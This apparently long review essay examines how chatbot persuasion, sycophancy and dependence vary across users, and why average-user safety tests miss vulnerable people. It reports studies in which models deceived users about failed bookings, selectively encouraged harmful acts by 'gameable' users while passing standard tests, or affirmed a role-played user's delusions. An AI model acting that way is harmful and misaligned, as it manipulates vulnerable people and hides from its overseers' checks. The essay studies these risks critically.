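The political scientist Alexander Coppock argues that most groups respond to persuasive information in the same direction and by similar amounts. Suppose supporters of a policy rate it 70 out of 100 and opponents rate it 30. Both groups read the same new evidence against it, and their ratings fall to 65 and 25. Both have moved five points, so they disagree as much as before. Coppock calls this "persuasion in parallel" because a graph of the two groups' opinions over time would show parallel lines.

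His argument counts against the idea that people reject unwelcome evidence or hold their views more strongly after seeing it. It also separates people's starting opinions from their response to new information. Party, age and education may strongly predict what someone believes about a tax but barely predict how much an argument will change that belief. If chatbots persuade in the same way, an average effect is a reasonable guide to the effect on most groups.

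Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck found support for this in 59 randomised experiments on political advertising, which Velez and colleagues cite for comparison with their own small effect. The title of that 2020 paper describes the advertisements' effects as small "regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver". But when an average effect is close to zero, groups can't differ much unless some move the opposite way. Conversations with chatbots have much larger effects, so people could differ more in how they respond.

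The openly persuasive conversation in Velez and colleagues' experiment partly fits Coppock's account. Supporters and opponents of basic income both moved towards the chatbot's position, supporters by 0.42 SDs and opponents by only 0.22. Supporters were not necessarily more susceptible, because the chatbot argued against basic income with them and for it with opponents, and its arguments against may have been better.

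A larger limitation is that Coppock's argument is about political information, and most of the groups in this research are political or demographic. The argument may not apply to someone who likes hearing from a chatbot that they were right in a family argument, because they haven't necessarily learned anything. It also doesn't predict whether a lonely person will miss a chatbot after a month of talking to it.

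### How large a difference could these experiments have missed?

Moderators are much harder to detect than average effects. Suppose researchers give half of N people a sycophantic chatbot and half a plain one, then measure an outcome whose standard deviation is σ. The standard error of a group's average, which measures its random error, is σ divided by the square root of the group's size. The squared standard error of the difference between two groups' averages is the sum of their squared standard errors.

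The average effect of sycophancy is the difference between two groups of N/2 people:

standard error = √(2σ²/N + 2σ²/N) = 2σ/√N

To find out whether loneliness changes the effect, the researchers split each group into lonelier and less lonely halves. They now have four groups of N/4 people, and compare the effect among lonelier people with the effect among the others:

standard error = √(4 × 4σ²/N) = 4σ/√N

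Suppose sycophancy has an effect of 0.375 SDs on the lonelier half of participants and 0.225 SDs on the other half. The average effect is 0.3 SDs and the difference between the halves is 0.15 SDs. The difference is half as large as the average effect and has twice the standard error, so its ratio to its standard error is only a quarter as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so researchers need 4², or 16, times as many people to detect the difference equally well. For an 80% chance of detection, they would need about 350 people for the average effect and 5,600 for the difference.

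Splitting people into a lonelier and a less lonely half loses information, because it treats someone slightly above the midpoint the same as someone extremely lonely. If the researchers used full loneliness scores, and those scores followed a bell curve, they would need about ten times the sample instead of 16 times.

In the main analysis of Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, sycophancy raised people's sense of being right by 1.03 points. If this effect were 0.8 points among people one SD below average on a personality trait and 1.25 points among those one SD above, the second group would be over 50% more susceptible. Even so, a sample of 800 would have only an even chance of detecting the difference, and a much smaller chance after correction for multiple tests.

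Hackenburg and colleagues' null results are more informative. Their tests detected a 1.6-point difference for issue knowledge, so the characteristics with no significant effect probably didn't change the models' advantage by much more than that. But the tests still measure the models' advantage over human persuaders.

Short questionnaires make it harder to detect which traits moderate a chatbot's influence. Cheng and colleagues measured the Big Five with ten questions, two per trait. If two questions correlate at 0.4, only about 57% of the variation in their combined score reflects what they have in common, and the rest is noise. An interaction would look about three quarters of its true size, and researchers would need 1.75 times as many people to detect it. Using ten questions of the same quality per trait would raise the 57% to 87%.

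Samples from online panels also contain few people with extreme scores. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, about 18 people in a sample of 800 score more than two SDs above average, so about nine would get each of two chatbot versions. Suppose loneliness makes no difference below that level, but sycophancy's effect is one SD larger above it. A standard analysis, which fits a straight line through all the scores, would estimate that each SD of loneliness adds only 0.05 SDs to the effect. Researchers would need nearly 11,000 people to detect that reliably.

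The people of most interest may also never take part in studies. Velez and colleagues invited 4.97 million voters, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. In their live experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked about fairly mild conflicts to avoid distressing anyone, so the results don't show how people respond to flattery about serious ones.

The experiments on sycophancy can't rule out moderate differences between ordinary people, or large ones confined to a few, but this isn't evidence that large hidden differences exist.

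### Comparing a trait with a design choice

Jones and colleagues measured students' need for cognition and varied how often the chatbot was right in the same series of experiments. Students one standard deviation below average in need for cognition switched to the chatbot's answer about 8 percentage points more often than those one standard deviation above. In the third experiment, students who saw the correct answer after each conversation switched 67% of the time if the chatbot had always been right before and 21% if it had always been wrong, a gap of 46 points, almost six times the difference associated with need for cognition.

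Showing students the correct answers cut the consistently wrong model's success rate by 27 percentage points, from 48% to 21%. That drop was more than three times the gap between students with high and low need for cognition.

Whether traits matter more than the chatbot's behavior depends on how much the chatbots being compared differ. A model that is always right and one that is always wrong differ more than any two chatbots people are likely to choose between. In the first experiment, an assistant that had been right half the time persuaded 80% of students, compared with 95% for one that had always been right. This 15-point gap was not quite statistically significant (p = .086) and was only about twice the gap for need for cognition.

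A fairer comparison is how much of the variation in people's decisions each factor accounts for. The difference between 67% and 21% accounts for about a fifth of the variation in who switched, if the two groups were equal in size. Need for cognition accounts for less than 1%. A better questionnaire might double or triple that share, but it would still be much smaller.

For one-off persuasion, the evidence suggests that what the chatbot does matters more than the user's traits. In randomised experiments, feedback, message length and a chatbot's verdict on the user have substantially changed what people believe or decide. The best evidence for a trait is that people who enjoy hard thinking resist persuasion somewhat better, but it comes from an exploratory analysis of students at one university. A particular trait could still make people much more susceptible to a particular tactic, because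 few experiments have been large enough to test this.

### Is dependence different?

There is less evidence about how a chatbot's design affects dependence. The title of Cheng and colleagues' paper refers to dependence, but participants rated only whether they would use the chatbot again for similar questions. Sycophancy raised that rating by 13%, but people can want to use a chatbot again without being emotionally dependent on it.

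In a longer study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic chatbot became more inclined to ask it, rather than friends and family, for advice (0.19 SDs) and were less satisfied with their real social interactions (0.20 SDs), but they spent no less time with other people. These changes could lead to emotional dependence, but they aren't the same as emotional dependence.

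These effects are small, and other trials have had similar or weaker results. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warm chatbots slightly increased the share of people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of the type of chatbot or conversation. By contrast, some traits have sizeable correlations with dependence. In surveys of Chinese users, loneliness correlated with emotional dependence at 0.19, and attachment anxiety correlated with problematic use at 0.475, although the second figure fell to about 0.20 after adjustment for other characteristics. For comparison, a difference of 0.20 SDs between two groups of equal size is equivalent to a correlation of 0.10.

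For dependence, traits therefore look at least as important as the chatbot's design. The trials give stronger evidence of cause, because they changed the chatbot and measured what followed, whereas the surveys can't show whether the trait or the dependence came first. But the trials lasted only three or four weeks, and some survey respondents had probably used chatbots for much longer.

Traits may also matter more for dependence than for persuasion, because people at home choose their own conversations and how long they last. In a persuasion experiment, the researchers decide both. When Ibrahim and colleagues had another 500 people try all three types of chatbot, 55% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them best, while the rest preferred a neutral or challenging one. If people who badly want reassurance pick the flattering chatbot and return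 to it every night, they could be more affected than others even if each conversation has the same effect on everyone. An experiment that assigns everyone the same chatbot for the same number of sessions removes most of that difference.

No trial has yet shown that lonely or anxiously attached people become more dependent than others when a chatbot is made warmer or more sycophantic. Even the three-week trial was too small to settle the question. If its four groups were about equal in size, it would usually have failed to detect a trait's influence even if sycophancy's effect was three times as large among people one standard deviation above average on that trait as among people one standard deviation below.

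## Does safety testing on average users miss the people most at risk?

Trials with hundreds of participants can miss large differences between users. Many of the safety tests companies run on chatbots involve no users. A developer typically prepares a fixed list of prompts, sends each one to the model as a new conversation, and has people or another model grade the replies. In a test for sycophancy, for example, a prompt might state a wrong answer and ask whether the model agrees. The developer then averages the grades into one score, such as the percentage of replies that endorsed the mistake.

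Safety testing assumes an average user, even if nobody chose to test for one. The prompts contain no history, so the model always replies to a stranger. The grader judges whether a reply would be safe in general, without knowing who might act on it. Averaging the results then hides any reply that is harmless to most people but dangerous to a few.

### How an average can hide a minority

Suppose a chatbot has a million users. It harms 10% of a vulnerable group that makes up 2% of them, and 0.1% of everyone else. These figures are hypothetical:

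| | Users | Risk of harm | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable group | 20,000 | 10% | 2,000 |
| Everyone else | 980,000 | 0.1% | 980 |
| All users | 1,000,000 | about 0.3% | 2,980 |

Vulnerable users make up 2% of all users but suffer two thirds of the harm. The average harm rate of 0.3% is about three times the rate for most users and less than one thirtieth of the rate for the vulnerable group.

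If the developer tests the chatbot on 50 randomly chosen people, there is a 36% chance that none of them is vulnerable (0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times). Even if one of them is, the test will probably find no harm, since that person has only a 10% chance of being harmed. The developer would need about 1,500 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one vulnerable user harmed. A panel that size would produce four or five cases of harm on average, too few to work out what the people harmed had in common.

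Average risk can also fall while the vulnerable group's risk rises. If an update raised this group's risk from 10% to 12% and halved everyone else's, the total number of people harmed would fall from 2,980 to 2,890, but the chatbot would harm 400 more vulnerable people.

This depends on how much the risk differs between groups. If the vulnerable group's risk were 0.2% instead of 10%, that group would suffer only 4% of the harm, and the average risk would describe everyone fairly well.

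### Judging the same advice for different people

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much a safety score depends on who the user is. They collected Reddit posts asking for advice about health or money and used a language model to turn them into general questions with no personal details. They kept 48 questions on eight topics, including debt, dieting and substance use.

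People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability for each topic. Each profile contained 14 facts about the client, such as age, income, debts, health and social network. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without seeing the profiles.

Another model, OpenAI's o3, scored each answer's safety from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), based on how likely the advice was to cause harm, how serious the harm would be, and whether the answer included adequate safeguards. It scored the same answers with and without a user's profile. The table shows the average scores across the three models that gave the advice.

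| | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Health | 5.0 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |

For highly vulnerable users, scores for all three models fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For health questions, the scores given without a user profile were closest to those for people of low vulnerability, such as those with good health and plenty of support, which suggests that the judge assumed this kind of user by default.

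One invented client was a 17-year-old girl who had recently regained weight after anorexia. The question was how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The advice was to eat less, weigh oneself once or twice a week and measure one's waist every two weeks. This is ordinary for most adults, but it could trigger a relapse in someone recovering from an eating disorder. Advice that people with a history of disordered eating should consult a professional came only at the end of the answer.

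Another example is less convincing, because the advice was better than the paper's description implies. A single father earning $18,000 a year, with $3,500 of high-interest credit card debt, asked what to do with a small inheritance. Kempermann and colleagues object that the AI told him to put the money in a savings account, where it would earn far less than his debt was costing him. But the AI suggested this only while he decided what to do, and its next step was to pay off any debt with interest above about 7% or 8%. Someone with little financial knowledge might still have got lost among the treasury bills and retirement accounts that followed.

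The models had no information about the anorexia or the debt, so these scores show the risk of giving everyone the same answer, not that the models failed to use what users told them.

### Would it help if users said more about themselves?

Real users often mention their circumstances, which might allow a chatbot to adjust its advice. Kempermann and colleagues tested this by adding one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. One version started with the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safety, and another with those that ordinary chatbot users said they would most likely mention.

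With five facts, the scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4 but remained about a point below the scores the judge gave without a profile. The choice of facts made no significant difference because the two lists were similar, sharing an average of 4.5 of their top five facts for health topics and 3.75 for financial ones. Users apparently know which facts matter, although what they say they would disclose may differ from what they type.

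Five facts may be too few, since the most vulnerable clients had several problems at once and the judge was given all 14. A model may also give much the same answer whatever facts about the user are in the prompt. Part of the remaining gap, which was about one point, could come from the judge's instructions. They allowed it to score an answer up to a point lower for a highly vulnerable user than the other scoring rules suggested, and up to a point higher for a user of low vulnerability.

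The paper describes the effect of adding context as minimal, but its detailed results suggest a larger effect. For highly vulnerable users, adding five relevant facts reduced the gap between scores with and without a profile by 49% to 62% for financial advice, depending on the model, and by 35% for Claude and 38% for Gemini for health advice. These gaps also seem to count disagreements in either direction. If so, they would not reach zero even if the two sets of scores had the same average.

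Kempermann and colleagues acknowledge that nobody checked the judge's scores against those of doctors or financial advisers. The size of the two-point drop is therefore uncertain, but its direction is plausible, since advice to eat less is riskier for someone recovering from anorexia.

In this study, vulnerability also included circumstances such as debt, illness and isolation. The profiles included a person's social network, but not extraversion, need for cognition or attachment style. The results support testing chatbots for different kinds of user, but they don't show that personality is a good way to choose those users.

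### Can training teach a model to single out vulnerable users?

In the examples so far, the chatbot treated everyone alike, and the harm depended on who received its advice. A chatbot that behaves badly only with certain people would be harder to catch. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training can produce such a chatbot without anyone intending it.

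Researchers trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn approval from users simulated by language models. After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards replies that had earned a thumbs-up and away from those that had earned a thumbs-down. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for people tempted by drugs, violence or theft. Most users approved of sensible advice, but a minority, whom the researchers called "gameable", approved when the therapist encouraged them to give in.

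A simplified calculation shows why a model might learn to treat a small group of users differently. Suppose 98% of users approve only of sensible advice and 2% approve only of encouragement. A model that gives everyone sensible advice gets 98% approval, and one that encourages everyone gets 2%. A model that can tell the two groups apart can get 100%, so training rewards it for identifying the 2% and encouraging them.

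Williams and colleagues found that even when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model encouraged those users' harmful wishes while giving the others appropriate advice. It relied on background information about each user, which typically described the gameable ones as gullible or too dependent on the therapist. The result held even when the descriptions did not call these users gullible.

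Standard tests did not detect the change when 2% of users were gameable, as the model's scores for sycophancy and toxicity were the same after training as before. This is worse than the hypothetical chatbot with a million users, whose average included the harm to the vulnerable group. If a model misbehaves only when the conversation contains signs of a gameable user, a test without those signs will miss it, however many prompts the test contains.

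The researchers also tried to prevent the behaviour by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. These made up as much as 75% of the data but did little to reduce the harm. They did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In a travel-booking task, however, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

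These experiments show that such targeting is possible, but they don't show that any company's chatbot does it. The researchers built the gameable users to reward bad advice and gave the model a description of each user's character. They repeated the main experiments with other models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are small compared with leading commercial systems.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. They used Claude models to flag conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that the chatbot might leave someone with false beliefs, or take over their moral judgements or personal decisions. Users gave a thumbs-up to a higher share of flagged conversations than of conversations overall.

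Ratings were also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief because of Claude. They were well below average when Claude had made a personal decision for a user who then showed signs of having acted against their own values, often by expressing regret. Thumbs-up ratings are therefore a poor way to detect false beliefs, because the people who hold them don't know they have been misled.

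Many companies train with a preference model, which predicts which replies people would prefer, instead of training directly on these ratings. Sharma and colleagues used 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers to test a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were. Users do sometimes reward replies that could harm them, so one part of the process Williams and colleagues simulated occurs in reality. Sharma and colleagues did not test whether Claude had learned to single those users out.

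### How concentrated is the risk in real use?

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) shows that emotional use of ChatGPT is concentrated among a small share of users. OpenAI ran this study of real conversations alongside the MIT trial. The researchers used automatic classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional signs, such as users seeking support, expressing affection or attributing human qualities to ChatGPT. They paid particular attention to about 6,000 heavy users of its voice mode.

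Even in this group, most people showed most of the signs in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The signs appeared regularly only among the top tenth of users, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. The researchers ranked users separately for each sign, so those who most often sought support were not necessarily those who most often expressed affection. Emotional use also isn't necessarily harmful, since someone who talks to ChatGPT about a bereavement every night may be coping well.

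In the trial, Phang and colleagues split participants into ten equal groups by time spent using the chatbot. The heaviest-using groups showed significant falls in socialising and rises in emotional dependence. Averaging over all participants would have made these changes look smaller. Participants who were lonelier at the start also tended to show more signs of emotion in their conversations, so loneliness may help predict who uses a chatbot this way.

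Sharma and colleagues came closer to measuring harm. In addition to the rated conversations, they analysed 1.5 million ordinary ones from one week in December 2025. The most common severe problem was a serious risk of distorting the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion that the government was persecuting them. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. A developer who checked 1,000 random conversations would have a 47% chance of finding no such case.

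About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Software development made up around 40% of all conversations, so a test that matched Claude's ordinary use would include many of these lower-risk conversations.

Roughly one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Disempowerment potential was more common when users were more vulnerable or more attached to Claude. But a model rated both the user's state and the disempowerment potential from the same transcript. It may have rated a reply more harshly because the user was distressed, or detected the distress only because a troubling reply prompted the user to say more.

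Sharma and colleagues counted conversations rather than people, so the roughly 1,140 severe cases in their sample (a rate of 0.076%) could have come from more than a thousand people or from a few dozen who kept returning. Phang and colleagues followed individual users but measured emotional use rather than harm. It is still uncertain, then, whether most of the harm from chatbots falls on a small minority, as in the hypothetical example.

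OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, more than a million people, show signs of severe distress such as suicidal thoughts or delusions, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026). The estimate relies on OpenAI's own classifiers and doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the distress. But if it is roughly right, a random sample of 1,000 users would include only one or two such people.

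### Did human trials leave out people in distress?

Some trials deliberately excluded the people most likely to be harmed. *GenAI-DBT* (2026) was a 30-day trial of a chatbot that taught students mindfulness. The researchers excluded anyone who reported suicidal thoughts or scored above 14 on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire with scores from 0 to 27, and gave those people information about mental health support. Of the 45 remaining participants, 42 finished.

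Studies can include people with real symptoms. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) included only people who scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or a similar anxiety questionnaire. But the researchers excluded people with psychotic disorders, severe addictions or active suicidal thoughts. They also required at least one follow-up questionnaire, which left out anyone who gave up on the chatbot straight away. They analysed 299 of 1,808 user records.

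Studies also excluded people for reasons other than distress. *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025), a study of chatbots for mild mental health problems, excluded people who strongly opposed using AI for mental health. *Mind the Style* (2026) compared a friendly chatbot with a more direct one and included only neurotypical native English speakers. Its results may not apply to autistic users, who might respond differently to a chatbot's manner.

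Researchers have good reasons for these choices. They shouldn't randomly assign a suicidal person to a chatbot that might make them worse, and a more uniform sample makes it easier to detect an average effect. But a finding that a chatbot did no harm applies only to the kind of people who took part. Excluding people with severe depression probably also removes many of the loneliest, which makes it harder to tell whether loneliness changes a chatbot's effects.

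The two largest month-long trials were more inclusive. Fang and colleagues, who ran the MIT trial, required only that participants be adults fluent in English. Kirk and colleagues recruited a sample that matched the UK census, monitored participants' welfare throughout, and kept 89% of them to the end. But a sample that matches the census on characteristics such as age and sex may still include too few people who are severely lonely or in crisis.

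Fang and colleagues lost far more of their participants. They enrolled 2,539 people, but only 981 met the requirements for completing the study. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which appears to describe the same recruits, reports that 1,911 people completed the first survey and 1,394 finished the four-week programme. People may have left because they were bored with the chatbot or because they were struggling, and these two reasons would bias the results in opposite directions.

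If 2% of the trial's 2,539 recruits had been highly vulnerable, about 51 vulnerable people would have started it. If they had dropped out at the same rate as everyone else, about 20 would have remained, or about two in each of the nine conditions. That is far too few to show whether any version of the chatbot was dangerous for them.

Researchers can recruit people in severe distress when they try to. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed people who had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year and had experienced suicidal thoughts, self-harm, emergency psychiatric care or a diagnosed mental health condition. Such a survey can show why these people turn to chatbots and what they think of the replies, but not whether the chatbot made them better or worse, because nobody assigned them to use one.

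Diel and colleagues identify a related problem in research on chatbots designed for mental health care. Studies of these tools usually involve professional supervision or special safeguards, but many of the worst reported outcomes, including suicides and delusions, involved people using ordinary chatbots on their own. Good results from supervised patients are therefore weak evidence that an ordinary chatbot is safe for someone alone in a crisis.

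### The case for testing universal harms

Tests that ignore differences between users can still protect vulnerable people. If a chatbot misleads nearly everyone, a developer can find this by testing almost any group of users, and correcting it should also help those at greatest risk. Cheng and colleagues found large average effects in their sycophancy experiments without selecting participants for vulnerability, and Jones and colleagues found that a consistently wrong assistant still persuaded 48% of students who received no feedback.

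Kirk and colleagues' trial provides similar evidence about emotional bonds. Across a broad sample, people with warm chatbots felt about 10 points more understood, on a 100-point scale, than people with cold ones. They also reported relying on the chatbot slightly more and feeling more comfortable sharing personal information. A company could reduce these effects by making its chatbot less warm, without identifying lonely users.

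Some dangers don't depend on the user's vulnerability. For example, a chatbot that helps someone carry out a cyberattack can harm people who have never used it. Kempermann and colleagues accept that tests for such dangers are essential, and they propose adding tests for different users to the existing ones.

General tests are also simpler, because a developer can repeat them for every new model and compare the results without collecting anyone's medical or financial history. Kempermann and colleagues had only three profiles for each topic and level of vulnerability, and they warn that covering every combination of user and situation could be impossible. Developers would have to choose which users to test for, and could easily miss a group nobody had thought of.

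A general improvement can be enough if it also helps vulnerable people. In the hypothetical example, halving everyone's risk would prevent 1,490 of the 2,980 cases of harm, including 1,000 in the vulnerable group, without the developer needing to know who is vulnerable. If the change halved the risk only for the other 98% of users, it would prevent just 490 cases. An average score can't show which of these has happened, so a developer who relies on general improvements still needs to check that they work for vulnerable people.

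General tests are least useful when a reply is reasonable for most people or when the model treats some people differently. A developer could remove all flattery from a chatbot without changing its dieting advice. It also wouldn't make sense to answer every question about weight as if the person asking had anorexia, because a man whose doctor has told him to lose weight needs practical instructions. Putting the warning about eating disorders before the instructions might help the 17-year-old with little inconvenience to the man trying to lose weight, but a developer who graded the reply for an average user would have little reason to move the warning.

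## How could the most affected users be tested for and protected?

A developer can have a researcher or another language model play a vulnerable person, to test how a chatbot treats such people without putting any of them at risk. Most such tests concern delusions and mental illness rather than loneliness or attachment style.

### Role-playing a user with delusions

*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) defines AI-associated psychosis as psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen in association with intensive or prolonged use of generative AI. It isn't a recognised diagnosis, and nobody has established that chatbots cause it. In reported cases, people typically believe that they are having a spiritual awakening, that the AI is conscious or godlike, or that it loves them back.

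Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, prefer the term "AI-associated delusions", because most affected people don't have the hallucinations or disordered thinking typical of psychotic illness. Some were isolated, short of sleep, taking stimulants or already mentally ill, but others had no psychiatric history. Testing only people with a diagnosis would therefore miss some of those at risk.

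One of the researchers played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5. Lee began by speculating about philosophy and became convinced that the world is a computer simulation. The chatbot took the name Anima, claimed to be developing a consciousness and helped him keep a log of the evidence. The researchers then gave this transcript to five other models as if it were their own earlier conversation, and added a new message from Lee, such as one about giving up his psychiatric medication.

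Each model answered 12 such messages three times: with no earlier conversation, with the first 50 turns and with all 116. It answered four more messages with the full conversation only. Human raters, who didn't know which model wrote each reply, scored the replies from 0 to 3 on risk (such as accepting the delusion or adding to it) and on safety (such as questioning the delusion or suggesting outside help).

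| | Average risk | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 2.12 with all 116 turns, while the two safer models intervened more strongly as the history grew. A test that used only opening messages would have underestimated the difference between GPT-4o and the safer models.

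*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises the study for testing only five models, using a loosely controlled script and leaving out delusions about the AI itself. The last criticism is only partly fair, because although Lee's main delusion was about the simulation, several of his messages concerned Anima's supposed consciousness. A bigger limitation is that Lee is one person. The scores show that models can differ enormously with the same user, but not whether any of them would respond differently to a lonely woman without delusions. Companies have since released newer models.

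### How SimAI builds a user

Role-play by experts is slow, so a developer can't easily repeat it for hundreds of different users. In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) tried to automate it with a simulated user whose thoughts, feelings and habits affect one another. For instance, anxiety might make a man avoid talking about his problems, which leaves him more isolated and then more anxious.

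SimAI uses two language models. The Observer turns a short profile into a network of events, thoughts, emotions, behaviours and bodily sensations, with arrows showing which ones cause or reinforce others. The researchers mark between 1% and 16% of the arrows as hidden, meaning the user doesn't recognise or mention them at first. The Actor then writes the user's side of a conversation, in which a well-chosen question can reveal a hidden connection.

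To train the Actor, the researchers had it produce several conversations from the same network. The Observer then tried to reconstruct the network from what the user said in each one. Training favoured the conversations that led to the closest reconstruction, so the Actor learned to express the network's connections through its behaviour instead of copying particular sentences. This rewards consistency with the network but, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't show that the network describes how real people work.

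Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees each wrote a patient profile and interviewed four simulators playing that patient. They gave SimAI the highest average score for authenticity, 4.60 out of 5. They scored it lower for staying in role (3.87, compared with 4.47 for the best alternative).

The network also added little variety. The underlying language model scored 0.94 on the researchers' measure of behavioural diversity when given only the profile, and the full system scored 0.97. Realism improved more, from 3.6 to 4.4 out of 5, but another language model gave those ratings.

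For the safety test, 42 simulated users had long conversations with three of the models that Nicholls and colleagues had tested, and the researchers used the same scoring method. Claude Opus 4.5 was again the safest, GPT-4o was the riskiest and Gemini 3 Pro came between them.

At least part of this test seems to have reused material from the role-plays, so it probably doesn't independently confirm their results. One user in the examples that Li and colleagues print calls the chatbot Anima and compares his body to a chrysalis, in nearly the same words as one of Lee's messages. The professionals' ratings don't provide that confirmation either, because the professionals interviewed patients with depression, anxiety, trauma, obsessive-compulsive disorder or suicidal thoughts, and none with psychosis.

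### Testing companion apps with personas

A simpler method is to have a language model play a written character, or persona, and talk to a real product. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested Replika this way. A clinical psychologist helped choose nine personas, who had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder or an eating disorder, or belonged to the incel community of men who resent their lack of sexual relationships. Companion apps can behave differently with a new user, so the model first chatted with Replika about the persona's life and then raised risky subjects.

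The researchers classified 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies as harmful. The rate reached 62.5% when personas with eating disorders talked about ways to make up for eating, and 56.2% when those with post-traumatic stress disorder talked about drugs or alcohol. These two rates each come from only about 15 to 30 replies, given one or two personas and a limit of 15 turns per scenario. All nine personas belonged to high-risk groups, and no ordinary persona raised the same subjects, so the test can't show whether Replika handles vulnerable people worse than others or handles these subjects badly with everyone.

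*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes a broader test, SIM-VAIL, which used simulated users to test nine chatbots. Three psychiatrists developed the user profiles, which combined five kinds of vulnerability with different intentions, such as seeking permission for a risky decision. Combining them this way makes it easier to separate the effect of a user's vulnerability from the effect of their intention. The researchers caution that the simulated users are approximations that they did not calibrate against real patients.

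### Does a simulated lonely user behave like a real one?

None of these tests compared simulated lonely or anxiously attached users with real ones. The closest evidence is about depression, and it is discouraging. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared 17 language models, which filled in psychiatric questionnaires as patients, with real people who had the same total scores. The simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than the real ones. Real people with depression have different symptoms. One may sleep badly while another feels worthless. The models tended to report nearly every symptom at a middling level.

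The models' simulated symptoms were also too severe. Models told they were mildly depressed had a median score of 12 on the PHQ-9, where 5 to 9 counts as mild. This weakens one of the checks Juneja and Lomidze used, which was that their personas scored in the severe or clinical range on standard questionnaires. Language models playing patients tend to score high whether or not the portrayal is realistic.

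People are better than models at pretending. In the same paper, students asked to fake an injury for money answered "not at all" about 90% as often as students who were really injured, while no model did so more than 37% as often. Filling in a form is easier than sustaining a conversation, but the result gives some reason to have a psychologist play Lee rather than a model.

Simulated patients also recover too fast. In *PSI-Bench*, Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026) compared them with people in conversations about depression. More than 40% of the human patients were still going over their problems after 16 turns, whereas the simulated ones had begun to move on by about the third. The human conversations were partly acted, so real patients might differ even more. A chatbot tested on a simulated lonely user could therefore look more comforting than it is. Simulators also gave more positive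 feedback than real people in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which compared 31 simulators with 451 people on practical tasks.

When researchers gave models a real patient's pattern of symptoms to put into words, instead of only a level of severity, the simulated interviews regained half to two thirds of their missing variation. More detailed profiles might also help simulate lonely users, if developers built personas from real lonely people's questionnaire answers. Less severe cases may still be difficult, which matters because most people with any trait have it to a moderate degree. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), simulated students with moderate signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder were less stable than those with strong signs or none.

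A more serious problem is that simulated users can't show whether loneliness makes people susceptible. Language models are trained on research about loneliness and chatbots, and on plenty of fiction about lonely people. A model playing a lonely man may act dependent on a chatbot because its training text links loneliness with dependence. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) raises a similar concern about simulated susceptibility to misinformation, where models may give too much weight to well-documented traits and too little to others. Simulated users are useful for testing how a chatbot responds to someone who expresses loneliness, but measuring its effect on lonely people requires studying real people.

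Replaying real conversations avoids some of these problems. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts from 18 people who said a chatbot had harmed them. In *DelusionEval*, they had current models reply at 589 points in those conversations. Every model behaved better than the original chatbots but still showed some of the harmful behaviour.

Part of that improvement isn't real, since GPT-4o, which had produced most of the original conversations, also did much better the second time. The researchers had selected conversations that went wrong, so regression to the mean alone would make a second attempt likely to go better. The replay also lacked the memory and hidden instructions of the real product. Because each user's next message comes from the old transcript, the method can't show whether a better reply would have calmed the person down.

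### Testing with more of the people at risk

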